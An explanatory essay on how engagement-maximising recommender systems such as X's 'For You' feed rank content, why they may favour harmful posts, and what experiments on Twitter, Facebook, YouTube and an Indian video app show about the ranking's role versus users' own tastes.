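# Engagement-maximising recommender systems and the cost of removing harmful patterns

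## How does a recommender that maximises engagement choose what to show?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items or accounts each user of an online service sees, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on YouTube or a list of suggested friends. Most large social platforms do this mainly by predicting engagement, meaning the user actions a service can record, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments, shares, follows and return visits. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Twitter and Reddit all used chronological order or some other scheme before moving to predicted engagement.

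Some of what is predicted to engage users is also associated with harm to them or to others. A company can remove these harmful patterns from its recommendations, but doing so may lower the engagement figures it uses to judge its product teams. This conflict starts in the ranking system, whose basic design is simpler than its size suggests.

### From a few thousand posts to one list

X, formerly Twitter, has published large parts of its ranking code, so its default "For You" feed is the easiest to trace step by step.

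When a user opens the feed, the system first gathers candidate posts. X's system collects recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts by strangers, according to the documentation released with its code in May (X, 2026). To find the strangers' posts, a model converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose lists best match the user's. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the company's 2025 release in *A Code-Level Audit of X* and put the pool at about 1,700 posts. Early filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

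A second model then uses the user's past likes, replies and shares to estimate how likely they are to take each of several actions on each remaining post. X's documentation lists fifteen actions. The author would welcome most of them, such as a like, reply, repost or follow. The four unwelcome ones are marking the post "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.

These probabilities have to become a single number before the system can sort by it. That number is the ranking score:

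score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The model learns the probabilities from data. People at the company choose the weights.

In an invented example, a service predicts three actions and gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a share 30. Post A is pleasant and Post B is angry.

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
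|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Comment | 15 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Share | 30 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Score | | | 0.55 | | 1.69 |

The system shows B first. The user is less than half as likely to like B as A, but five times as likely to comment on it and three times as likely to share it. The weights on comments and shares more than make up for the lower chance of a like. The sum counts angry comments the same as grateful ones.

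Post B has real counterparts. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had contributed most to users seeing "ragebait", because angry replies led the system to show people more of it. Engadget reported his statement in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*.

The same month, X added its actual weights to the published code, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today listed them: 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. The outlet described these as points per action, which is misleading. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, so a single report does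 not cancel 468 likes. The large weights partly compensate for the rarity of the actions they apply to, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a one in ten thousand chance of reporting it, the two terms are +0.025 and −0.023, which nearly cancel.

In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found that the system applies a series of multipliers to this sum, with default values of 0.75 for posts by accounts the viewer does not follow and 0.75 for replies. A reply from an account the viewer does not follow therefore keeps about 56% of its score. X also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author so that one account cannot fill the screen. The system then sorts the posts by score, keeps the top of the list, and finally filters out deleted posts, spam, violence and gore.

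Outsiders can't be sure how closely all this matches what runs on X's servers. Live settings can differ from the code's defaults and between groups of users. Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code in use, a general limit on such releases that Bekavac and Mayer stress. There is little doubt about the outline, though, since other companies describe the same steps.

In the last step, the system learns from the user's response. The user's actions are immediately added to the history that the model uses for the next request, so an evening of arguing can change the feed by the following morning. More slowly, the company retrains its models on the accumulated records of all users. Those records cover only what the system chose to show, so they contain no evidence of how people would have responded to posts that nobody saw.

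Recommending people works in much the same way. Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* (2024) describes how Facebook gathers profiles, such as those of friends of friends or members of the same groups, scores them by how likely the user is to engage with them, and removes those that may break its rules. The main predictions are whether the user will send a friend request and whether the other person will accept it. An accepted request counts as a success regardless of how the two people later treat each other. The inputs include the share of mutual friends, the number of requests the suggested person has declined, and whether that person has uploaded the user's contact details.

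### Why companies rank by engagement at all

It is easy to treat engagement as a cynical choice. There are good reasons for it, and any replacement has to compete with them.

One advantage of engagement data is its quantity. Almost every item that appears on a screen produces a data point, even if it is only the number of seconds before the user scrolls on, and collecting it costs the company next to nothing. Asking people what they want produces far less data. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the best public account of the alternatives, reports on a workshop of 18 people, most of them from large platforms. Five of the seven platforms represented already used surveys about individual items, but each survey reached only a small fraction of users and items. Companies train models to predict the missing answers. One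 platform reported that such predictions typically had only a weak correlation with the real answers, about 0.2.

Then there is money. Most of these services live on advertising, and a user who stays longer sees more advertisements.

Engagement also partly reflects what people value. When platforms kept a group of users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods, those users spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it, and the gap lasted for months or years. In experiments in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. These comparisons are not a clean test of engagement ranking, because the normal feeds also used measures of quality, and time spent is itself a form of engagement. But people choose whether to come back, and a ranking unrelated to what they want would be unlikely to bring more of them back. Participants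 in the workshop thought that actions that take effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or saving a post for later, were better signs of future use than a quick tap.

### How a product team decides on a change

Companies change weights, filters and models all the time, and they decide on most of these changes by A/B test. A random share of users gets the changed product, and the team compares them with everyone else. Because the groups are random, a difference larger than noise is an effect of the change.

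The team names in advance the success (or target) metrics it hopes to improve and the guardrail metrics that the change must not worsen beyond a set limit. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) formalises the rule. A change passes if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail metric is significantly "non-inferior", meaning the data rule out a loss larger than the limit.

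The second half of that rule requires the test to show that any loss is small, not merely to find no loss. A harmless change can therefore fail because the test was too small or the metric too noisy. This risk grows with each added guardrail. If a harmless change has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 59% chance of passing them all.

Whether a harmful pattern is removed depends largely on which metrics count as goals and which as guardrails. Suppose a team stops recommending posts like B and reports of harassment fall, which counts as a success. If the guardrail on time spent allows a drop of at most 0.2%, and the change reduces time spent by 0.5%, it does not launch. Now suppose another team increases comments by showing more posts like B. That change launches unless somebody has made harassment a guardrail.

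Product teams work for engagement gains as small as half a percent. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, reported in *AgentX* (2026) on a set of AI agents that propose, program and test changes to its recommender, with guardrails that can veto a launch. In three weeks, the agents turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes. These increased time in the app by 0.561% and added over 100 million yuan in annual revenue, which the company counted as a major success. A safety measure that reduced app time by half a percent would have cancelled nearly all of that gain in time.

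Tests of whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. One reason is that each extra week of testing delays the next decision. Another is that clicks and watch time respond within days, while retention, the share of users still using the product after a given time, takes months to show a difference. Companies also run longer comparisons, in which they withhold a team's new features from a group of users for six to twelve months and judge the team on the difference between that group and other users. Some effects of removing harmful patterns may show up only on this longer timescale, after most of the individual launch decisions have been made.

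### Four ways to take a harmful pattern out

"Removing" a harmful pattern can mean several things, and they cost different amounts. Posts A and B make the differences visible.

The bluntest way to handle a harmful item is to filter it out. The item never appears, whatever its score, and the items ranked below it move up. X's last check for spam and gore works like this, as do the integrity filters that Meta applies to friend suggestions. A filter makes a yes-or-no judgement on every item, so each mistake either hides something harmless completely or lets something harmful through with its score unreduced.

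A gentler option is to lower B's score. The system multiplies the 1.69 by a factor below one and ranks B against the remaining candidates. Halving it gives 0.85, which still puts B first. A comes first only if the factor is below about 0.33. The effect of a demotion therefore depends on the other candidates. The same factor can move a post far down the feed for a user with many high-scoring alternatives but change nothing for a user with few. YouTube has used this method on videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style.

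A company can also drop an input to the model without changing the items or the weights. Suppose the comment and share predictions for B relied on the fact that people who had argued with this author before tended to do so again. Without that input, the model might put B's chance of a comment at 0.02 and of a share at 0.01. B's score would fall to 0.64, still just ahead of A. The effect is hard to predict because the model may recover much of the lost information from its other inputs. Uploaded contact details would be a natural input to drop from friend suggestions. X's current design leaves less to drop, because the company says it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature (an input that engineers define) and lets the model learn directly from the user's engagement history.

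The last option is to change the objective, meaning what the score rewards. In 2021 Facebook stopped giving political posts any credit for predicted comments and shares. If B is political, its score falls from 1.69 to 0.04. YouTube made a broader change in 2012, from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. X also changed its objective in response to ragebait. Bier called the change a "15x boost" to the reply predictor for friends' posts. In the published code, as interpreted in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 when the author and the viewer follow each other. An angry post by a stranger keeps its score under this change but competes with friends' posts that now score higher.

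Much of the appeal of changing a recommender's objective is that no one has to label individual posts as harmful. But the change also affects harmless posts that benefited from the old objective. If the recommender stops giving credit for comments, a recipe with a long, friendly thread loses its advantage along with a post that started a quarrel.

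## Why would maximising engagement favour things that predict harm?

A ranking score contains no term for harm. An equally engaging recipe would have scored as high as the angry Post B. So if harmful items score well more often than chance would explain, something must connect harm to engagement, or the data must not record the damage. Researchers and companies have proposed several explanations, which can all be true at once but rest on different assumptions. Different evidence would count against each.

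### People do things they don't want to do

Ranking by engagement treats behaviour as a sign of what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question this with the example of a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who goes by behaviour alone refills the bowl when a guest empties it, whether the guest loves chips or hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

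Their model splits one user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and only its benefit counts as the user's welfare. (Whether impulsive choices deserve more respect than that is a question about paternalism.)

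The model has four quantities:

- *v*, the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested
- *W*, what the user would have gained by spending that time elsewhere
- *q*, the "span", or the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more
- *p*, the "moreishness", or the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is getting something out of the app. This phase lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but it can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That adds p/(1−p) items on average, each at a loss of W. Adding the phases together gives:

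session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

welfare = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

Raising p makes the session longer and the user worse off. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the figures are:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the reflective self expects a visit to be a net loss and stops opening the app. The company sees engagement climb with every adjustment until the user abruptly quits. When only moreishness varies, engagement is always highest at the setting that leaves the user with no net benefit.

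The company can't tell from session lengths alone whether a change has raised or lowered welfare. Suppose it starts from the first row. If it improves its content so that the span rises to 0.75, sessions double to four items and welfare doubles to 8. If it instead raises moreishness to two thirds, sessions also double to four items, but welfare halves to 2.

The company in this model wants its users to be happy, so the result doesn't depend on greed. It assumes that users correctly judge what a visit is worth to them on average, and that content doesn't change their tastes.

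In the model, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If moreish content is also more enjoyable, welfare can rise with engagement up to a point and then fall. Engagement can be a misleading measure of welfare even if users have no impulsive self. For example, a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that answers their question.

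Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a company to find out whether its users are staying on impulse. It can survey them after sessions of different lengths, or suggest a break and see who leaves. If users are just as satisfied after long sessions, and few leave at a break, they are probably not staying on impulse.

Users might also retrain the recommender by ignoring what tempts them. Shirali (2025) works out what this would take in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. Suppose tempting videos hold a user for ten minutes and worthwhile ones for five. The recommender gets more viewing time by showing tempting ones unless the user refuses them more than half the time. Each refusal means giving up some immediate enjoyment, so only users who look far enough ahead will think it worth doing. Retraining becomes much easier if users can send a signal that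 takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest.

### A measure that becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the more general idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the observation about statistical regularities in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it, from work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The measure may be only loosely correlated with the goal (regressional). The correlation may break down at extreme values (extremal). Raising the measure may not advance the goal, because one does not cause the other (causal). Or other people may game the measure (adversarial).

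*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple case in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. For a feed, the measure is engagement, the goal is value to the user, and the error is everything else that makes people click.

The damage from optimisation depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose value and error are independent and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero and the same spread. A post with an engagement score of 4 then has an expected value of only 2, but higher-scoring posts are still better on average. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values, this relationship can reverse among the top-scoring posts, with higher scores going with lower value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that when extremes are rare in both, a dependence between value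 and error does not change the nature of the effect.

A recommender that picks a few dozen posts from a pool of 1,700 selects from the top end of the scores, where large errors matter most. But the mathematics doesn't determine which kind of error a real feed has. Goodhart's law also doesn't predict harm by itself, since a feed full of harmless nonsense would be an example of it too. Harm arises only if the largest errors fall on harmful posts, and that needs a separate explanation, such as the impulsive self.

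*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the effect by how far the true reward falls from its peak as optimisation gets stronger. A company could run a similar test by ranking more and more strictly on predicted engagement and asking users to rate the results. If the ratings never fell, that would be evidence against the law, at least over the range tested.

### Creators respond to the score

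So far we have treated the set of posts as fixed, but in practice people write posts to get them recommended. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a game between creators. Each creator decides how much quality and how many "gaming tricks", such as clickbait or offensive language, to put into a post. Both increase engagement, but tricks take less effort. Readers like quality and dislike tricks, and they won't read a post that leaves them worse off than doing something else. The platform shows the post with the highest engagement among those a reader would accept.

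In the paper's main example, engagement is quality plus tricks. In a simple case, the reader's benefit is 1 plus quality minus tricks. A post with neither has an engagement of 0 and gives the reader a benefit of 1. A rival who adds one unit of tricks raises engagement to 1 and cuts the benefit to 0. More tricks alone would drive the reader away, so the next rival has to add quality as well. With 0.5 units of quality and 1.5 of tricks, engagement is 2 and the benefit is still 0. Creators keep outdoing each other in this way until the effort is no longer worth the chance of winning.

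Clickbait rises with quality, so the best-made posts also have the most of it. Making clickbait harder to produce lowers the average quality of what people read, because creators still need it to win and have less effort left for quality. The paper concludes that publishing the ranking formula, which makes it easier to game, could improve quality. Readers may not gain much, since the extra clickbait can cancel out the extra quality.

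Engagement ranking can also leave readers worse off than choosing posts at random. When posts are chosen at random, tricks don't get a post shown more often, so creators don't use them and the reader in the example keeps the benefit of 1. This result holds when all readers are alike and would get some benefit even from a plain post. When readers differ in how well they tolerate tricks, engagement ranking is sometimes better for them than random choice.

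Ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, but only if readers have very different tolerances, so that each creator aims at one small group and puts little effort into quality. With identical readers, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking.

The model assumes that readers can judge a post before they read it, which fits clickbait poorly. The evidence from real posts is also thin. Immorlica and colleagues drew on a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users described tweets from their own feeds. They used the author's apparent anger to measure tricks and the number of likes to measure quality. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, and close to zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. But likes are a form of engagement, so an angry tweet may have many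 likes because its tricks worked rather than because of its quality.

A better test would compare what creators post before and after a platform changes its weights. If their posts don't change, they aren't responding to the score, and this explanation is wrong.

### Engagement rises towards the line

Mark Zuckerberg gave the best-known explanation from inside a company. On 15 November 2018, the Facebook chief executive told reporters that people engage more with content as it gets closer to what the company's rules prohibit. He added that this "seems to be true regardless of where we set our policy lines", according to Facebook's transcript (2018).

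Zuckerberg gave more detail in a note the same day, which appears in e-mails released by the Dutch health ministry (Ministerie van VWS, 2020). He wrote that people engaged more with such borderline content "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like" it. The pattern applied to almost every category, including sexually suggestive photos and offensive posts that fell short of hate speech. He thought it might also apply to the groups people join and the pages they follow.

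The simplest explanation for why the peak moves with the line is that engagement keeps rising as content becomes more provocative, and a rule only cuts the curve off. The most engaging content allowed is then whatever sits closest to the line. That is why Zuckerberg argued against relying on stricter rules alone. Instead, Facebook would train AI systems to detect borderline content and show it to fewer people the closer it came to the line, so that creators would gain nothing by approaching it.

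Users' impulses could explain why maximising engagement favours things that predict harm. *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) reports that sexual and grotesque images keep teenagers on a platform by making them feel unable to look away.

Zuckerberg described the pattern without giving numbers, so outsiders can't tell how steep the curve was or how Facebook measured a post's closeness to the line. Borderline posts might also have come from accounts with larger or more active audiences, which would raise their engagement regardless of how close they were to the line. His account would be wrong if, among posts shown to similar people, engagement peaked well short of the line, or if the peak stayed in the same place when the line moved.

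Facebook's parent company, Meta, later avoided controversial content for several years "even at the cost of engagement", then changed course in January 2025, according to the technology blog Daring Fireball (2025).

### The most active users supply most of the data

A recommender learns from users' actions, and some users act far more than others. Suppose a tenth of users write 30 comments a month and everyone else writes one. That tenth supplies 77% of the comments. A system that learns from comments will therefore mostly learn that group's tastes, even if they are unusual.

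D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) tested a political version of this idea in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They showed 432 Americans lists of ten news articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Each participant clicked on one article and then said whether they would like or share it. Those with strongly left-wing or right-wing views said they would about half the time, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

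In a second experiment, with 1,534 participants, each person's choices changed the list that later participants saw. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same ranking. The other gave likes and shares about a hundred times the weight of a click and built separate rankings for the left, the centre and the right. In the second version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on the most extreme articles from their own side, and 15–20% less often on centrist ones. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly.

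In this loop, the most partisan users push the articles they like up the ranking, and more moderate users on the same side then click on them partly because they are near the top. The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for likes together, but the paper's simulations varied them separately and found that personalisation had the stronger effect. "Extreme" here describes the outlet's politics and doesn't mean that the article harmed anyone.

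D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest testing their explanation on Wikipedia, Reddit and Bluesky. If it is correct, rewarding engagement should amplify extreme content less on services where activity is spread more evenly across the political spectrum. If the effect is just as strong there, that would be evidence against the explanation.

Facebook staff seem to have had a similar worry. *Ethical behavior in humans and machines* (2020) cites a press report that internal committees urged the company to lower the scores of posts by "superusers" on the far left and far right.

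### The harm happens somewhere else

Some harms never reach the data used to compute the score, because they appear much later or affect someone other than the user. A user who watches videos about extreme dieting tonight may become ill months later, and nothing in the data connects the two. If a teenager likes and shares a video that mocks a classmate, the recommender records a success, and it may have no data on the classmate, who may never have opened the app.

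In the scoring formula, an unrecorded harm has a weight of zero. X's large penalty for reports doesn't fix this, because the viewer in this example is enjoying themselves and is unlikely to report the post. Friend suggestions scored on accepted requests have the same gap. In his 2018 note, as released by Ministerie van VWS, Zuckerberg acknowledged that a review process built on user reports could not remove harmful content that people didn't report.

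With a weight of zero, harm neither raises nor lowers an item's rank. Harmful items still need some other advantage, such as being moreish or provocative, to reach the top. The missing data explain only why the recommender doesn't then demote them.

This explanation would be weak if the recorded data already included the harm, for instance because victims reliably reported it or left the service, and the company traced this back to the recommendation. A company could check by surveying users and the people around them some months after a recommendation, then adding predicted harm to the ranking score. If the ranking barely changed, the existing data must already have captured most of the harm.

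### The case for engagement

People mostly use things because they get something out of them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues found that personalised rankings gave consumers substantially more value than a list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. The long comparisons with chronological feeds showed that engagement ranking also helps to keep users, and Cunningham and colleagues report that adding measures of quality and survey answers can keep more of them. Their finding suggests that a company can make a mistake by pursuing engagement too narrowly, though how well retention works as a long-run test is a separate question.

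A company also has a financial reason to keep its users satisfied, because those who leave bring in no revenue. In *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) model an app that chooses between content that earns more now and content that users like better. A user's good and bad experiences add up over time, and the total determines how likely the user is to return. The app does best by favouring content users like when a small improvement in satisfaction has a large effect on use. This incentive can be stronger when users who leave are hard to win back, because the app then loses more revenue with each departure.

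The threat of losing users is weaker where they have little choice, as on a network they need for work, or where habit brings them back whether or not they are satisfied. The threat also doesn't rule out the failures described above. In the two-self model, users leave as soon as a visit does them more harm than good, and in the clickbait game, readers refuse any post that would leave them worse off. In both models, people still end up getting almost nothing from a product they keep using.

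Researchers who work with real engagement data can be cautious about inferring welfare from use. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, says that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but avoids precise claims about welfare because different motives can lead to the same choices. Even if retention closely tracks users' welfare, it leaves out people like the mocked classmate, who can't punish the app by leaving it.

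## Is the ranking or the user's own taste responsible for exposure to harmful content?

A feed can fill up with angry posts because the ranking pushes them up, or because the user follows angry people and clicks on what they write. Most of the explanations above depend on both causes. Ranking by predicted engagement favours angry posts only if somebody engages with them, and the impulsive self in the two-self model can react only to what the system shows.

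Because the ranking and the user's taste work together to cause exposure to harmful content, no experiment can assign a fixed percentage to each. Researchers can change the ranking while keeping the users the same, which shows how much exposure the ranking adds for people with those tastes. The amount depends on what they replace the original ranking with.

### Twitter's ranking compared with the newest posts

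The obvious replacement is a chronological feed of posts from the accounts a user follows. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared this kind of feed with Twitter's algorithmic feed in February 2023, with 806 active Twitter users in the United States. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated both sets in a random order, judging the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the opposing political side (the "out-group").

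| Share of political tweets that | Newest first | Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| were hostile to the out-group | 38% | 46% |
| came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

The algorithm raised the shares of angry and hostile political tweets by about a fifth each. But even without it, 38% of political tweets were hostile, and those came from accounts the users had chosen to follow. The algorithm also showed users more tweets from the opposing political side, so it did not create a filter bubble. The tweets it selected made users feel slightly worse about that side.

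Users' behaviour suggests they wanted these tweets, since internal tests at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service. But when asked directly, users rated the algorithm's tweets barely higher than the chronological ones overall, and its political tweets lower. Twitter's ranking therefore served users' taste better if "taste" means what people react to than if it means what they say they want.

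The researchers then re-sorted each user's roughly 20 tweets by this stated preference. Anger, partisanship and hostility all fell, but the fall in hostility came mostly from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed. Such a feed might be calmer but also more of an echo chamber. So some of the hostility is there because people want it, even on reflection, but much of it isn't. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility, users got just as much of what they had asked for and far less hostility. The trial was limited, because there were only about 20 tweets per user to choose from and the engagement ranking had picked half of them.

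An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network, supports the same conclusion. An engagement-based feed amplified moral, emotional and toxic posts around the 2024 US election, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026).

Replies may be one reason why people's behaviour differs from their stated preferences. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 US users of X said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, while posts the algorithm amplified tended to clash with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026), but people often replied to posts whose values they rejected, and the algorithm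 seemed to learn more from replies than from more common actions. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch, but it is consistent with what X's former head of product said about the reply predictor.

### Random delivery on an Indian video app

A chronological feed still reflects the user's taste, because users choose which accounts to follow. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) reduced the influence of that choice by working with an Indian app similar to TikTok, which she calls TipTop. Its users, about 200 million people, rarely follow one another and mostly watch what the app recommends.

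From February 2023, 2 million randomly chosen users got a feed that ignored their history, while 6 million kept the normal one. The users had agreed to experiments in the terms of service but did not know they were in this one. Kalra analysed the 231,814 of these users who used the app in Hindi and had been active before the experiment. Google's Perspective software scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to drive someone out of a discussion, and Kalra counted a post as toxic if its text scored above 0.2. Most of the toxic political posts attacked Muslims.

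The "random" feed ignored treated users' individual tastes but still partly reflected the average user's. The app had replaced the list of numbers that sums up each person's preferences with random numbers drawn from around the average user's.

The results for the first month depended heavily on what people had been watching. Kalra sorted users into five groups by the share of toxic posts in their earlier feeds:

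| Group | Toxic posts viewed, normal feed | Toxic posts viewed, random feed | Change in all posts viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest earlier exposure | 10 | 13 | no fall |
| Highest earlier exposure | 38 | about 19 | −23% |
| All users | 19 | about 14 | −14% |

The random feed cut views of toxic posts by 27% on average. The users most drawn to these posts saw almost four times as many as those least drawn to them with the normal feed, and about one and a half times as many with the random feed. Personalised ranking had doubled exposure for the first group and reduced it for the second.

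Users given the random feed spent 35% less time on the app, or about two and a half hours less a month. Kalra estimates that extending the random feed to everyone would have cost the company about 4 million rupees (roughly $48,000) in advertising revenue in the first month. Both figures reflect the removal of personalisation for every kind of post, including the devotional pictures and good-morning greetings that made up most of what people viewed, so they are a poor guide to the cost of removing toxic posts alone. In a later survey, the users with the highest earlier exposure to toxic posts reported spending more time on other apps, where they may have found similar material.

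Kalra's summary for the 2026 Oxford Internet Institute talk *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* attributes the 27% fall in toxic views mainly to reduced use by people with more interest in toxic posts. The averages in her paper suggest a more even split. Viewing 14% fewer posts with the same mix would have reduced toxic views by only 14%, so the rest of the fall must have come from a smaller share of toxic posts. Even in the group with the most interest in toxic posts, where toxic views halved, total views fell by only 23%.

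Treated users searched more often for what they had lost, but this made little difference because searches led to only 0.01% of the posts viewed. Sharing was a clearer sign of demand. Treated users shared 20% fewer toxic posts, a smaller drop than in the number they viewed, because they became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. We would expect this if people want to share a certain number of such posts and have fewer to choose from.

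Kalra concludes that users' behaviour is hard to change. Her survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and it was large enough to rule out a shift of five percentage points. She also estimates that cutting exposure by 1% cuts toxic sharing by only 0.16%, but that estimate comes from a model that assumes fixed tastes, so it isn't separate evidence that tastes are fixed.

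### Switching a ranking off and switching it on

The best-known feed experiments ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election and were published in 2023. In one, academics working with Meta moved consenting users to a chronological feed. These users saw a substantially different mix of political content and used the services less, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Another experiment in the same project removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds and did not reduce polarisation either.

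These findings concern what people think and don't establish how much harmful material the ranking shows. They may also have come too late to detect an effect on opinion. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility in the summer of 2023.

At the time, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers paid 4,965 US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, so some users switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and others did the reverse.

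Switching the ranking on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Switching it off had no measurable effect. Neither change affected how much people disliked the other party.

The algorithmic feed contained 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 27% more posts by political activists than the chronological feed, but 58% fewer posts by news organisations. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, found a similar pattern. Provocateurs and influencers gained visibility in the engagement feed, and most of those that lost visibility were news organisations.

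People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists, and those follows remain even if the algorithm is later switched off. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Activists' posts are not harmful in themselves, but people could come to follow abusive accounts in the same way and keep seeing their posts.

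If earlier recommendations led Twitter users to some of the hostile accounts they follow, part of the 38% in the chronological feed is also due to the ranking, and Milli and colleagues' figure of a fifth understates the ranking's effect. The same possibility weakens the case that Kalra's users had fixed tastes, because they too had spent months with a personalised feed before she studied them. Follows matter little on TipTop, but habits formed by earlier recommendations might persist in the same way that follows do on Twitter.

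Another possible cause of the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off is that people who had chosen the chronological feed react more strongly to an algorithmic one. Gauthier and colleagues still found the difference after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but they could not adjust for personality.

### Automated viewers and offline tests

Automated viewers have no tastes of their own, so they offer another way to separate the effect of ranking from that of taste. Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak (2026), in *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, ran automated browsers on YouTube, with 1,000 of these "sock puppets" in each of 18 conditions. Each one first watched about 100 videos, of which none, a quarter or half were harmful. It then went through 30 rounds of picking a recommended video, favouring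 those near the top of the list. A classifier used titles and descriptions to flag videos involving physical harm, sexual content or hate.

On the homepage, the share of harmful recommendations rose by 2.5 percentage points for puppets with clean histories and by 0.6 points for those whose histories were a quarter harmful, but fell by 1.7 points for those whose histories were half harmful. A viewer can evidently get more harmful recommendations without seeking them out. Overall, the recommendations seem to have drifted towards the middle rather than towards extremes, which would make sense if YouTube gradually gave less weight to a taste that the puppets had stopped showing.

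Where a recommendation appeared on YouTube mattered more than these changes did. After 30 rounds without any intervention, 8.5% of homepage recommendations were harmful, compared with 0.9% of those listed next to a video.

Li and colleagues also tested software on the viewer's side that moved likely harmful videos to the bottom of the list, so that the puppets chose them less often. YouTube itself then recommended fewer harmful videos. The rise for clean histories shrank from 2.5 points to 0.8, and the fall for half-harmful histories grew from 1.7 points to 3.1. YouTube's algorithm had not changed, so the difference came from what the puppets watched. Replacing harmful videos with random harmless ones worked less well, perhaps because unrelated videos gave YouTube little information about what to recommend instead.

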